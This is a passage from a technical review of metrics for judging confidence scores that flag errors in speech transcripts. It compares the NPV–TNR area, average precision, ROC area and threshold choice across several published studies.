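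Common programs can give different areas for the same classifier. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, examined ten programs that they estimate had contributed to more than 3,000 published studies. The ten programs returned six different areas, from 0.416 to 0.684, for one classifier of blood cells. That classifier output only yes or no, so nearly all the cells had tied scores. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams came first, tenth or last depending on the program and its settings. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to avoid joining points on the curve with straight lines and to state which program and method they used.

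Software libraries also describe the same step sum in different ways. The documentation for *average_precision_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, distinguishes the step sum from the area found by joining the points with straight lines, which "can be too optimistic". Lightning AI's *Average Precision* gives the same formula but describes the result as equivalent to the area under the curve. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.pr_auc*, from a toolkit for estimating the uncertainty of language models, imports the scikit-learn function under the name "PR-AUC" and lets users choose which class is positive. Wang and colleagues do not say how they joined the points for AUC-NT.

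Boyd, Eng and Page compared eight methods of estimating the area under the curve on simulated data, where they could calculate the true area. Average precision was among the three they recommend, because it converged on the true area for all three score distributions they tried. Joining each point to the next by its highest precision was worse. When the sought class had few members, most methods overestimated the area.

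They also found that one theoretically attractive method, the "achievable" precision-recall curve, consistently overestimated the area in the simulations, even with 10,000 examples. To build this curve, one discards every threshold on an ROC plot that a random mixture of two others would beat, then converts what remains into a precision-recall curve. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) recommends it for judging how well scores separate the classes. It probably overestimates the area because it selects the thresholds that happened to do best on the test data. Davis and Goadrich had warned about this and said to select the thresholds on separate data. Plain average precision seems the safer choice for comparing confidence scores.

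Boyd, Eng and Page also give a simple 95% confidence interval:

$$\text{AP} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{AP}(1-\text{AP})}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of errors, not the number of words. The margin is about 0.04 for the transcript, which has 500 errors. With 50 errors it would be about 0.14, which is larger than many of the differences between methods that papers report. The true uncertainty is probably larger than these margins because errors in the same recording tend to be correlated.

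### The area depends on how many errors there are

Random flagging gives an NPV equal to the error rate *e* at every threshold, so the area under its curve is also *e*. An AUC-NT of 0.20 is therefore four times the random level if 5% of the words are wrong, but no better than random if 20% are.

Subtracting *e* from the area corrects only the score of a useless detector, because the area of a useful one changes with *e* by a different amount. In the table below, only the error share varies, while the TNR and false-flag rate of every threshold in the transcript stay the same.

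| Error share | ROC area | Average precision | Average precision minus *e* | Normalised area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The detector is equally good at separating errors from correct words in all three rows, yet its lead over random scores triples.

The last column follows a proposal by Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*. They point out that even the worst possible ranking, with every correct word below every error, has an area above zero. By the time such a detector reaches the errors it has flagged all the correct words, and its NPV then climbs slowly to *e*. The resulting area is

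$$A_{\min} = 1 + \frac{1-e}{e}\ln(1-e)$$

which is about 0.025 at an error share of 5%. The normalised area subtracts this minimum and divides by 1 minus the minimum, so that scores run from 0 to 1 on every dataset. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues prefer this to subtracting the random level, which leaves a different range for each dataset. They say that it reduces the effect of the error share without eliminating it, and in the table it hardly even reduces it.

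Wang and colleagues encountered the problem when they tested their confidence model with eight speech recognisers on recordings of medical conversations. Some recognisers used an LSTM network as their encoder, the part that processes the sound, and others used a transformer. They also differed in whether they transcribed speech as it came in and whether they built words from letters or longer fragments.

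| Recogniser | Words correct | ROC area | AUC-NT | AUC-NT minus share not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, streaming, letters | 73.2% | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| LSTM, non-streaming, letters | 76.7% | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Transformer, streaming, fragments | 78.4% | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| LSTM, streaming, fragments | 78.4% | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Transformer, streaming, letters | 79.0% | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
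| Transformer, non-streaming, letters | 79.6% | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| LSTM, non-streaming, fragments | 82.5% | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Transformer, non-streaming, fragments | 83.1% | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Wang and colleagues caution that AUC-NT values are comparable only between recognisers with similar accuracy. Of the two recognisers with 78.4% accuracy, the transformer has a slightly better AUC-NT. The least accurate recogniser has the best AUC-NT overall, but this does not show that the confidence model works best with it.

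Comparing recognisers with the same ROC area shows how much of the drop comes from the error share. Among the three with an ROC area of 0.89, AUC-NT falls from 0.77 to 0.73 to 0.70 as accuracy increases. Among the three at 0.88, it falls from 0.72 to 0.70 to 0.67. But the confidence model also separates errors less well for the two most accurate recognisers, whose ROC area is 0.86. As a rough check, if the error share fell from 26.8% to 16.9%, the average precision of the invented scores from the transcript would fall from 0.75 to 0.66. That is about half of the actual drop in AUC-NT from 0.77 to 0.58, so the other half may well be a real loss of quality.

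Subtracting the share of incorrect words happens to work fairly well here, as the last column shows. Between error shares of about 17% and 27%, the average precision of the invented scores rises nearly as fast as the error share. Between 1% and 5%, it rises six times as fast, so the same subtraction would be very misleading for a recogniser that makes few mistakes.

### Proposed corrections

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, work on detecting payment fraud, where the share of fraudulent transactions can change tenfold from one day to the next. They wanted a precision-based measure that would change only if the detector did. Their solution is to calculate what precision would be at a fixed reference share, *e*₀. In the terms used here, this is the Bayes formula with *e*₀ in place of *e*:

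$$\text{NPV}_0 = \frac{e_0\cdot\text{TNR}}{e_0\cdot\text{TNR} + (1-e_0)\cdot\text{false-flag rate}}$$

With a reference share of 20%, the transcript's NPV of 0.39 at a threshold of 0.7 becomes 0.75. Converting the whole curve this way gives the three detectors in the error-share table the same area, as it should. Siblini and colleagues checked the formula on credit card data against the slower method of randomly discarding items until the classes have the desired proportions, and the results were very close.

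The choice of *e*₀ still matters. On four datasets where the target class made up less than 1% of the items, Siblini and colleagues set the reference share to 50% and found that the corrected area ranked models more like the ROC area than like the original precision-recall area. They recommend a reference share close to the real one. The correction also requires the counts behind the curve, so readers can't apply it to a published AUC-NT. It further assumes that the confidence scores of errors and of correct words each keep the same distribution when errors become more common, but a noisy room may change both distributions.

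Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, object to averaging precision at all. The area takes an ordinary mean where F1 uses a harmonic one, and they show that it can favour a model with a lower expected F1. They rescale both axes so that the value *e* becomes 0 and 1 stays 1. For errors as the class sought, the rescaled rates are

$$\text{NPV gain} = \frac{\text{NPV}-e}{(1-e)\,\text{NPV}}, \qquad \text{TNR gain} = \frac{\text{TNR}-e}{(1-e)\,\text{TNR}}$$

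Straight lines between points are valid on this plot, and the area is directly related to the expected F1 gain. Substituting the Bayes formula simplifies the NPV gain to 1 − (false-flag rate / TNR), which does not contain *e*. But the TNR gain does, so the area still depends on *e*.

The gains are also hard to interpret when errors are rare. At a threshold of 0.7, the transcript has an NPV gain of 0.92 and a TNR gain of 0.96, even though most of the flags are false and 40% of the errors are missed. An editor would learn more from the original rates. Siblini and colleagues find the area under the gain curve hardly usable when the class being sought is extremely rare, because nearly all values are close to 1.

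### Entropy scores, rescaling and noise

Laptev and Ginsburg used AUC-NT to look for better scores that need no additional training. A recogniser's top probability ignores how the rest of the probability is distributed. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.97. The remaining 0.03 might belong to a single rival or be spread evenly over thirty, and entropy distinguishes the two cases. Laptev and Ginsburg got their best results with Tsallis entropy,

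$$H = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\Bigl(1-\sum_v p_v^{\alpha}\Bigr)$$

where *p<sub>v</sub>* is the probability of token *v*. With *α* below 1, small probabilities count for more. At their preferred value of 1/3, the entropy with thirty rivals is about ten times the entropy with one. Ordinary (Shannon or Gibbs) entropy is less than twice as high. They turn the entropy into a confidence score between 0 and 1, either linearly or with an exponential function, and take the minimum, mean or product over a word's tokens.

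They tested the scores on LibriSpeech's clean and harder recordings, and on pure noise, where every word the recognisers output is made up. The table shows results for one of their two recognisers, a Conformer-CTC model.

| Score | Clean: ROC area | Clean: AUC-NT | Harder: ROC area | Harder: AUC-NT | Invented words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, product | 0.822 | 0.146 | 0.847 | 0.324 | 37% |
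| Gibbs entropy, product | 0.827 | 0.190 | 0.854 | 0.375 | 40% |
| Tsallis entropy, mean | 0.886 | 0.365 | 0.903 | 0.452 | 33% |
| Tsallis entropy, minimum | 0.846 | 0.308 | 0.880 | 0.470 | 38% |

Laptev and Ginsburg recommend Tsallis entropy with the minimum, which also did well with their other recogniser. Across the two recognisers, its AUC-NT was 1.5 to 4 times that of the top probability. The last column, though, uses the threshold that flags about 5% of the correct words in the harder recordings, and there the recommended score catches hardly more inventions than the top probability. The mean, which has the highest AUC-NT on clean speech, catches the fewest. A large gain in AUC-NT can evidently disappear at the threshold someone wants to use, at least when the errors are of an unusual kind.

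Their comparison of rescaled scores shows what the area under the curve leaves out. All four scores below come from the other recogniser on the harder recordings, with *α* = 1/3 and the minimum taken over tokens. Rényi entropy depends on the same sum as Tsallis entropy.

| Entropy and scaling | AUC-NT | Expected calibration error | NCE | Mean Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, exponential | 0.472 | 29.0% | −2.22 | 0.307 |
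| Rényi, exponential | 0.472 | 19.3% | −1.63 | 0.258 |
| Rényi, linear | 0.472 | 5.9% | 0.14 | 0.097 |
| Tsallis, linear | 0.472 | 2.9% | −0.16 | 0.009 |

The ROC and correct-word areas are also identical, because all four scores rank the words in the same order. Each score is an increasing function of the others, and taking the minimum preserves this relationship. However, the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, differs tenfold.

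The last column gives the average of Youden's index (TNR minus the false-flag rate) over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Laptev and Ginsburg use it to measure how much of the scale is useful for setting a threshold. With linearly scaled Tsallis entropy, almost none of the scale is useful, because the scores crowd together near 1. This also helps explain the low calibration error, since a recogniser that gets about 95% of its words right looks well calibrated if its confidence scores are nearly always close to 1.

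A narrow range makes a threshold harder to set by hand but need not make a detector worse. The best value of Youden's index should be the same for all four scores, since they give the same ordering. Laptev and Ginsburg report about 0.62 for three of them but only 0.44 for linear Tsallis entropy, presumably because the thresholds they tried were too far apart to hit the best one in its narrow range. Taking the thresholds from the sorted scores themselves avoids this problem.

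They also mixed noise into the harder recordings at four levels and report that error detection improved as the noise got louder. They attribute this to a recogniser assigning lower confidence to its mistakes when noise causes them. But louder noise also means more errors, which raises AUC-NT even if the scores separate errors no better than before. They report only AUC-NT for these tests, so readers can't tell the two effects apart.

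The clean and harder recordings in the earlier table allow a partial answer. The recogniser's word error rate is 2.7% on the clean set and 6.1% on the harder one. If only the error share changed, the odds that a flag is right would rise by a factor of about 2.34 at every threshold, and an NPV of 0.146 would become 0.286. High NPVs have less room to rise, so an AUC-NT of 0.146 could reach at most 0.286 this way. The top probability's AUC-NT rose from 0.146 to 0.324, so at most about four fifths of the increase came from the larger error share.

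For the recommended Tsallis score, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.51, above the observed 0.47, so the error share alone could account for the whole increase. Still, all four scores in the earlier table had ROC areas about two to three percentage points higher on the harder recordings. Their explanation is probably right but incomplete, and AUC-NT greatly exaggerates the improvement.

### Recall at a fixed precision

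Someone who already knows the minimum NPV they need can report the highest TNR that meets it instead of the area. If errors are the positive class, this is recall at a fixed precision. Among the thresholds in the transcript, the highest recall is 0.40 with at least 50% precision and 0.20 with at least 70%. This measure also depends on the share of words that are wrong. If that share were 20% and the TNRs and false-flag rates stayed the same, recall at 70% precision would be 0.60.

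*Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) reports a single number for the NPV–TNR curve, alongside average precision, for six ways of finding errors in live transcripts. The aim is to use the detected errors to ask speakers to repeat a few words. The recordings come from distant microphones at meetings and dinner parties. Each speaker also wore a microphone, and the researchers ran the same recogniser on that cleaner audio. A token counts as an error if the transcript of the cleaner audio corrects it or restores a missing word just before it. Mistakes that cleaner audio wouldn't fix, such as confusing two words that sound alike, don't count.

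Of the six methods, Laptev and Ginsburg's Tsallis entropy needs no training beyond tuning *α*. The other five are trained on the new labels. They include Wang and colleagues' model, detectors by Qiu and colleagues (2021) and Peng and colleagues (2026), and TruCLeS, which predicts how closely a word resembles the reference. Parashar and colleagues' CF-Gain model combines features of the sound, the preceding text and the recogniser's probabilities. The table covers AMI, a set of meetings, and DiPCo, a set of dinner parties. Random scores would have an average precision of 21.5% on AMI and 19.3% on DiPCo.

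| Method | AMI: average precision | AMI: recall at 50% precision | AMI: recall at 70% precision | DiPCo: average precision | DiPCo: recall at 50% precision | DiPCo: recall at 70% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 38.7% | 23.8% | 4.0% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 11.0% |
| Qiu and colleagues | 55.1% | 58.5% | 25.3% | 42.1% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 52.9% | 56.3% | 18.3% | 35.4% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
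| TruCLeS | 47.7% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 32.3% | 1.9% | Never reached |
| Peng and colleagues | 47.2% | 46.0% | 3.8% | 41.1% | 25.9% | 1.7% |
| CF-Gain | 56.5% | 61.7% | 32.5% | 44.1% | 36.6% | 10.0% |

On AMI, the trained methods have clearly higher average precision than entropy. On DiPCo, the detector by Qiu and colleagues has slightly higher average precision than entropy (42.1% against 41.3%) and higher recall at 50% precision. But a system that may interrupt speakers only when at least 70% of its flags are right would catch 11.0% of the errors with entropy and 2.5% with Qiu and colleagues' detector. CF-Gain has the highest average precision on DiPCo, but its recall at 70% precision is slightly lower than entropy's.

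As on DiPCo, the two measures disagree on CHiME-6, a larger set of dinner parties. The detector by Peng and colleagues has higher average precision than entropy (57.1% against 51.0%) but lower recall at 70% precision (11.2% against 18.5%). A small difference in average precision can also hide a large difference in recall at the chosen precision. On NOTSOFAR-1, a second set of meetings, CF-Gain has an average precision of 59.8% and the detector by Qiu and colleagues has 56.5%, but at 70% precision CF-Gain catches 39.4% of the errors and the other detector catches 25.9%.

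The odd results on DiPCo are probably due partly to its small training set, which has only 0.7 hours of recordings. When Parashar and colleagues trained CF-Gain on the 28.5 hours of CHiME-6 instead and tested it on DiPCo, it caught 24.4% of the errors at 70% precision, more than twice as many as entropy did.

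## The case for measures that ignore how common errors are

AUC-NT, F1 and recall at a fixed precision all fall when errors become rarer, even if the confidence scores separate errors from correct words as well as before. The area under the ROC curve stays the same. Its defenders prefer it for this reason, and several argue that the usual advice against ROC curves when one class is rare is a misunderstanding.

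Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) make this case with simulations in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They created datasets of 10,000 items in which the target class made up 1%, 10% or 50%, and kept the score distributions of three detectors of different quality fixed across those shares. Over 1,000 repetitions, each detector's median ROC area was the same at all three shares, as was the detectors' ranking. The precision-recall area changed drastically with the share. Subtracting the random level or dividing by it did not remove the effect. Dividing also fails for the transcript's invented scores, where average precision is 17 times the random level at an error share of 1% but 3.5 times at 20%.

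Saito and Rehmsmeier had run a very similar simulation nine years earlier and drawn the opposite conclusion. At one threshold, one of their detectors finds 500 of the 1,000 items it is meant to find. It also raises 160 false alarms when the data contain 1,000 other items, and 1,600 when they contain 10,000. Both cases give the same point on the ROC curve, but about three quarters of the alarms are right in the first case and only about a quarter in the second. Saito and Rehmsmeier object that the ROC curve does not show this difference. Richardson and colleagues reply that the detector is no worse in the second case, and that anyone who knows the share of each class can calculate the precision from the ROC point.

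The disagreement is about what the measure is for, not about the arithmetic. An editor has to deal with the false flags, so they need to know how common errors are. Someone comparing recognisers of different accuracy, such as the eight that Wang and colleagues tested on medical conversations, would prefer a measure that doesn't depend on this.

### When the ROC area does change

When the error rate changes, the ROC area stays the same only if the scores of errors and of correct outputs each keep the same distribution. Richardson and colleagues show this with a program that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target. Adding randomly chosen non-binding parts to the test data left the ROC area unchanged and lowered the precision-recall area. When they instead added copies of the non-binding part with the lowest score, the ROC area rose towards 1 and the precision-recall area did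 not change.

The same thing could happen with the 10,000-word transcript. Suppose the doctor also dictates 9,500 words of standard headings, and the recogniser gets them all right, with higher confidence than in any of its errors. The ROC area would rise from 0.88 to 0.94, because half of the correct words would now have higher confidence than every error. AUC-NT would not change, because a rising threshold would flag every error before any heading. Richardson and colleagues say that in such cases the ROC area correctly reflects an easier task. That is fair, but the editor would get the same flags at any useful threshold. Neither area is safe to compare across datasets without knowing how they differ.

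The full ROC area can also miss differences among the most suspicious outputs. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two detectors with the same ROC area of 0.8, but one placed far more of the sought items at the top of its ranking. Richardson and colleagues accept the example and suggest measuring only the area where the false-flag rate is low, up to 0.1 by default. This partial area distinguished the two detectors and did not depend on the class shares. On the antibody data, the full ROC area was 0.89 for a leading program and 0.87 for a simple baseline that used only how often each position binds. The gap between them was 0.07 with the partial area, compared with 0.02 with the full area.

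A limit of 0.1 is too generous when errors are rare, though. In the transcript it allows 950 flags on correct words, so even a detector that caught all 500 errors could have an NPV of only 0.34. Richardson and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies. The same limit would allow nearly 10,000 false positives there. A sensible limit has to depend on the error share, which the ROC area was supposed to leave out.

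Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) review 32 measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They reject the partial ROC area for a similar reason, but see no grounds for calling the full ROC area misleading.

### Which improvements each area rewards

The most detailed criticism of the precision-recall area comes from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They start by writing both areas in the same form. Set the threshold at the score of each error in turn, and average over all the errors:

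$$\text{AUC-ROC} = 1 - \text{average}\left(\text{false-flag rate}\right)$$

$$\text{AUC-NT} = 1 - (1-e)\cdot\text{average}\left(\frac{\text{false-flag rate}}{\text{share of outputs flagged}}\right)$$

The second line follows from Bayes' rule. A flag is false with probability 1 − NPV, which equals (1 − *e*) times the false-flag rate, divided by the share of outputs flagged. A threshold of 0.7 flags 7.75% of the transcript's words, with a false-flag rate of 0.05, so 1 − NPV is 0.95 × 0.05/0.0775 = 0.61, which matches the NPV of 0.39 in the table.

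The factor 1 − *e* is the same for every detector tested on the same data, so it cannot affect their ranking. Dividing by the share of outputs flagged can change the ranking. This share is tiny at low thresholds, so false flags there reduce AUC-NT far more than false flags at high thresholds do.

McDermott and colleagues then consider the smallest possible improvement. Two neighbours in the ranking are in the wrong order if a correct word has slightly lower confidence than an error, and swapping their scores fixes this. Here are ten words, with the least confident first:

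correct, **wrong**, correct, correct, correct, **wrong**, correct, correct, correct, correct

There are two swaps to choose from, one for each error.

| Order | AUC-ROC | AUC-NT |
|---|---|---|
| As listed | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| First error moved up one place | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Second error moved up one place | 0.75 | 0.45 |

There are 16 ways to pair an error with a correct word, and each swap puts one more of these pairs in the right order, so AUC-ROC rises by 1/16 both times. AUC-NT rises by 0.25 for the first swap but only 0.03 for the second. The theorem shows that, in general, fixing a pair raises AUC-ROC by the same amount wherever the pair is, but raises AUC-NT more when the pair is nearer the suspicious end.

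For ordinary average precision, the second half of the theorem usually holds, but not always. If a threshold at an error's score flags *n* words, moving that error up one place raises its NPV by the old NPV divided by *n* − 1. This gain normally shrinks further down the list, because *n* grows and NPV falls. But suppose a list starts with ten correct words, followed by ten errors, one correct word and one last error. Swapping the tenth correct word with the error just below it raises AUC-NT by 0.0008, while swapping the last two words raises it by 0.0022. The proof fails in this case because it includes the false flag that the swap removes but omits the accompanying change in the number of flags. A detector whose ten most suspicious words are all correct is unusual, so the exception probably matters little in practice.

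McDermott and colleagues conclude that class imbalance should not decide between the two areas. They are right about the direction of the effect, since AUC-NT tends to give more weight to the suspicious end at any error share, but the strength of the effect depends on that share. With the transcript's scores, a fix near the threshold of 0.3 counts about 8 times as much as one near 0.97 if half the words are wrong, about 155 times as much if 5% are wrong, and nearly 1,000 times as much if 1% are wrong.

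McDermott and colleagues recommend different measures depending on what users need. They recommend the ROC area for comparing models when nobody knows yet how people will use them, since there is then no reason to value fixing one ranking mistake over another. They also recommend it when missing a case is very harmful, as in cancer screening, because users will set a threshold that flags many cases, and ranking mistakes among the most suspicious cases will make no difference. The precision-recall area suits tasks where false alarms are expensive, such as picking a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. An editor with little time has much the same need. A hospital that insists on catching nearly all transcription errors is closer to the screening programme, although McDermott and colleagues say the ideal measure for screening would favour fixing mistakes among the least suspicious cases,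 which neither area does.

This advice is weakest where it assumes that giving equal credit for every fix is neutral. Even before choosing a threshold, we know that people who check transcripts will rarely be willing to look at a third of the words. Yet most of the ROC area's shortfall from 1 comes from thresholds they would never use. In the transcript, the shortfall is about 0.12, and three quarters of it comes from the last fifth of the errors, those with scores above 0.9. Suppose a better confidence score removed all 133 false flags at the threshold of 0.5 and changed nothing above it. The editors would get 200 flags, all real errors, instead of 333. AUC-NT would rise from 0.42 to 0.54, but the ROC area would rise by only 0.002, which most researchers would treat as noise.

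Saito and Rehmsmeier re-analysed five programs that look for the genes of microRNAs, which are small regulatory molecules, and found that the two areas can differ widely on real data. Real genes made up 7% of the first test set, where the false candidates were shuffled versions of real ones, and 0.8% of the second, which came from a worm's genome.

| Program | First set: ROC area | First set: precision-recall area | Worm: ROC area | Worm: precision-recall area |
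|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.559 | 0.886 | 0.054 |
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.945 | 0.772 | 0.106 |
| ProMiR | 0.974 | 0.801 | 0.711 | 0.035 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.976 | 0.707 | 0.024 |
| RNAfold | 0.964 | 0.670 | 0.706 | 0.015 |

On both data sets, the tool with the highest ROC area is not the one with the highest precision-recall area. On the worm data, RNAmicro has a much higher ROC area than MiRFinder but only half the precision-recall area. A biologist who can test only a few dozen candidates would probably do better with MiRFinder, while one who wants to find most of the genes would probably prefer RNAmicro.

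### Groups with different error shares

McDermott and colleagues also raise a concern about fairness when the data come from two groups of speakers and the recogniser makes far fewer errors with one of them. According to their third theorem, as this group's error share approaches zero, the swap that would raise AUC-NT most almost certainly involves two words from the other group.

The theorem assumes calibrated scores for the group with few errors, and calibration explains most of the result. If 1% of a group's words are wrong, at most 2% of its words can have a stated error probability of 50% or more, since otherwise those words would contain more errors than the whole group has. If 5% are wrong, the limit is 10%. The most suspicious words, where AUC-NT rewards improvement most, therefore come mainly from the group with more errors. The proof assumes that the most suspicious pair is always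 the most valuable one to fix, so the exception described above applies here too.

A simulation tested this effect on two groups, with 5% and 1% of items in the sought class and an initial ROC area of about 0.85. One version fixed a single misordered pair at each of 50 steps, choosing a random pair to improve the ROC area or the most suspicious pair to improve the precision-recall area. The other version repeatedly shuffled the scores by up to three places and kept the best of 15 shuffles (20 according to the appendix). Selecting for the precision-recall area mainly helped the 5% group, and in the shuffling version the ROC area of the 1% group fell. Selecting for the ROC area improved both groups.

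These simulations are quite artificial. Each group had 200 members in the first version and 100 in the second, so the 1% group contained only one or two items of the class being searched for. The first version also builds in the theorem's conclusion, because it assumes which pair is best to fix instead of calculating it.

The results on real data were mixed. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four datasets about income, reoffending, bar exams and deaths in intensive care, and compared groups by sex and by race. They checked whether models with a higher overall precision-recall area tended to favour the group with more positives, and whether this tendency was stronger than for the ROC area. The results showed no consistent pattern where the groups had similar shares of positives, but the tendency was stronger where the shares differed more. Across the eight comparisons, the rank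 correlation between the difference in shares and the size of the effect was 0.905. However, the largest difference was less than threefold, compared with fivefold in the simulation, and positives made up at least 9% of every group. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about errors that make up 1% of a transcript.

For transcription, the effect would not obviously be unfair. If a recogniser makes more mistakes with speakers with strong accents, choosing a confidence score by AUC-NT would tend to improve the flags on their words. Speakers it transcribes more accurately might get worse flags on their few errors. A simple precaution is to compute TNR and NPV separately for each group.

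### How the claim spread

McDermott and colleagues also looked into why so many researchers believe that the precision-recall area is better whenever one class is rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers by keyword, narrowed the results with language models and checked the remaining papers by hand. This and a separate manual search turned up 424 papers that make the claim. Of these, 167 cite nothing in support, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim. The most common wrong citation is Davis and Goadrich, who argued that the precision-recall *curve* can be more informative when classes are unequal in size but did not say that its *area* is better for ranking models.

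The claim is still common. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (2026), a paper on finding faults in industrial equipment, calls the precision-recall area particularly informative for unbalanced data. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier and repeats Wang and colleagues' 2021 mistake by warning that abundant normal samples may dominate the ROC area.

Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2026) answer Richardson and colleagues directly in *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*. They tested four classifiers on card fraud, protein locations and ozone levels, where the rare class made up 0.17% to 3% of the items. They trained each classifier on the original data and with four ways of rebalancing the classes. They report that even poor models had high ROC areas. The main measures they recommend are F2, a version of F1 that weights recall more than precision, and the Matthews correlation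 coefficient (MCC). For transcripts, MCC would be the correlation between being flagged and being wrong.

Some of their reasoning is flawed. They say that comparisons between pairs of negatives overwhelm the ROC area, but their formula contains no such pairs. They wrongly credit Davis and Goadrich with proving that the precision-recall area is strictly more informative when positives are rare, the kind of mistaken citation that McDermott and colleagues complain about. They claim that nearly any reasonable classifier gets a ROC area of at least 0.90 on very unbalanced data, but all five programs in the worm table fall below that. They favor MCC and F2 partly because these rank the models most consistently with the other measures. But MCC and F2 are calculated from the same counts at the same threshold, so it would be surprising if they did not largely agree with each other.

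The complaint about high ROC areas is reasonable if readers take 0.95 to mean that a detector is ready for use. But McDermott and colleagues point out that it has no bearing on which model is better, since a simple formula could spread the values out without changing the ranking. Medical researchers are divided too. *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* (Ventura, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) concludes from clinical data that the ROC area is insufficient when classes are unequal in size, and recommends reporting measures for each class. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of the review by Van Calster and colleagues, still lists the ROC area as essential, along with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness and a plot of the scores for each class.

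### Choosing a threshold with Youden's index

Arguments for using the ROC area to compare models do not justify choosing a threshold from the ROC curve alone. The usual way to choose a threshold from the curve is to maximise Youden's index, which is the TNR minus the false-flag rate. The index is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal, and it is 0 for random flagging and 1 for perfect flagging. Laptev and Ginsburg averaged it over all thresholds. The table compares Youden's index with the two measures that Imani and colleagues recommend.

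| Threshold | Errors flagged | Correct words flagged | Youden's index | MCC | F2 for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 133 | 0.39 | **0.47** | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 475 | 0.55 | 0.45 | **0.54** |
| 0.9 | 400 | 1,425 | **0.65** | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 0.97 | 450 | 2,850 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Youden's index is highest at a threshold of 0.9, where the editors get 1,425 flags on correct words and 400 on real errors. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 flags another fifth of the errors and another tenth of the correct words, so the index goes up by 0.10. But this adds 950 flags on correct words and only 100 on errors.

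The index keeps rising as long as each newly flagged word is more likely to be wrong than a word picked at random. When the threshold is raised from 0.7 to 0.9, about 9.5% of the newly flagged words are errors, above the overall share of 5%, so the index rises. From 0.9 to 0.97, only 3.4% are errors, so it falls. Van Calster and colleagues likewise say that maximising the index implicitly treats the overall share of cases as the best probability threshold. They reject using the index to set thresholds because missed cases and false alarms almost never matter equally in medicine.

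The index is also highest at the same threshold however rare errors become, as long as the rates at each threshold stay the same. If 20% of the words were wrong, a threshold of 0.9 would flag 1,600 errors and 1,200 correct words, which many editors would accept. If 1% were wrong, it would flag 80 errors and 1,485 correct words, or about 19 false flags for every real one. An editor might still want that threshold if a missed error could kill someone, but the choice should then be based on an explicit estimate of the harm from missed errors and false flags.

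### Reading a curve and ranking by its area

McDermott and colleagues criticize the use of areas under curves to rank models. They accept that a precision-recall curve can be closer than a ROC curve to what matters in deployment, and describe curves mainly as a way to show a model's users how it performs at different thresholds. Richardson and colleagues likewise call the precision-recall curve highly informative for comparing classifiers on the same dataset. Van Calster and colleagues don't object to showing either curve, but in their experience neither adds much to the ROC area and a measure of clinical usefulness.

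This criticism therefore doesn't undermine Wang and colleagues' main proposal, which is to pick the threshold from the NPV–TNR curve. An editor who wants at least half of the flags to be real errors can read the best TNR directly off the curve, provided errors are as common in the editor's text as in the data behind the curve. The critics' arguments apply to the paper's other use of the curve, ranking confidence models by AUC-NT. That ranking favours models that do well on the most suspicious words. It suits editors with little time, but a hospital that wants to catch 90% of the errors could choose the wrong model by relying on it.

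Van Calster and colleagues also object that the precision-recall area has no clear interpretation, although Boyd, Eng and Page had already given it one, and that it ignores the healthy patients whom a test correctly clears. In a transcript, those patients correspond to unflagged correct words, which the editor spends no time on. Van Calster and colleagues concede that such cases may be largely irrelevant in some uses outside medicine.

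The choice of area often doesn't change which model ranks higher. *Resolving power* (2023) shows that the two areas rank a pair of models the same way if one model's curve is at least as high as the other's everywhere. The rankings can differ only when the curves cross, and the precision-recall area then favours the model that does better at low false-flag rates. The same paper warns that precision-recall curves are imprecise when the sample is small and one class is rare, so an apparent crossing may be due to chance. If the curves cross and users know roughly what NPV or TNR they need, comparing the models at that point is more useful than comparing either area.

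## The case for deriving the threshold from costs

An editor who wants at least half of the flags to be real errors is implicitly judging how bad a missed error is compared with a false flag. In decision theory, someone states that judgment first and then calculates the threshold from it.

Let *c*<sub>miss</sub> be the cost of leaving an error unflagged and *c*<sub>false</sub> the cost of flagging a correct output. If an output has probability *p* of being wrong, leaving it alone costs *p* · *c*<sub>miss</sub> on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*) · *c*<sub>false</sub>. Flagging is cheaper when

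$$p > \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

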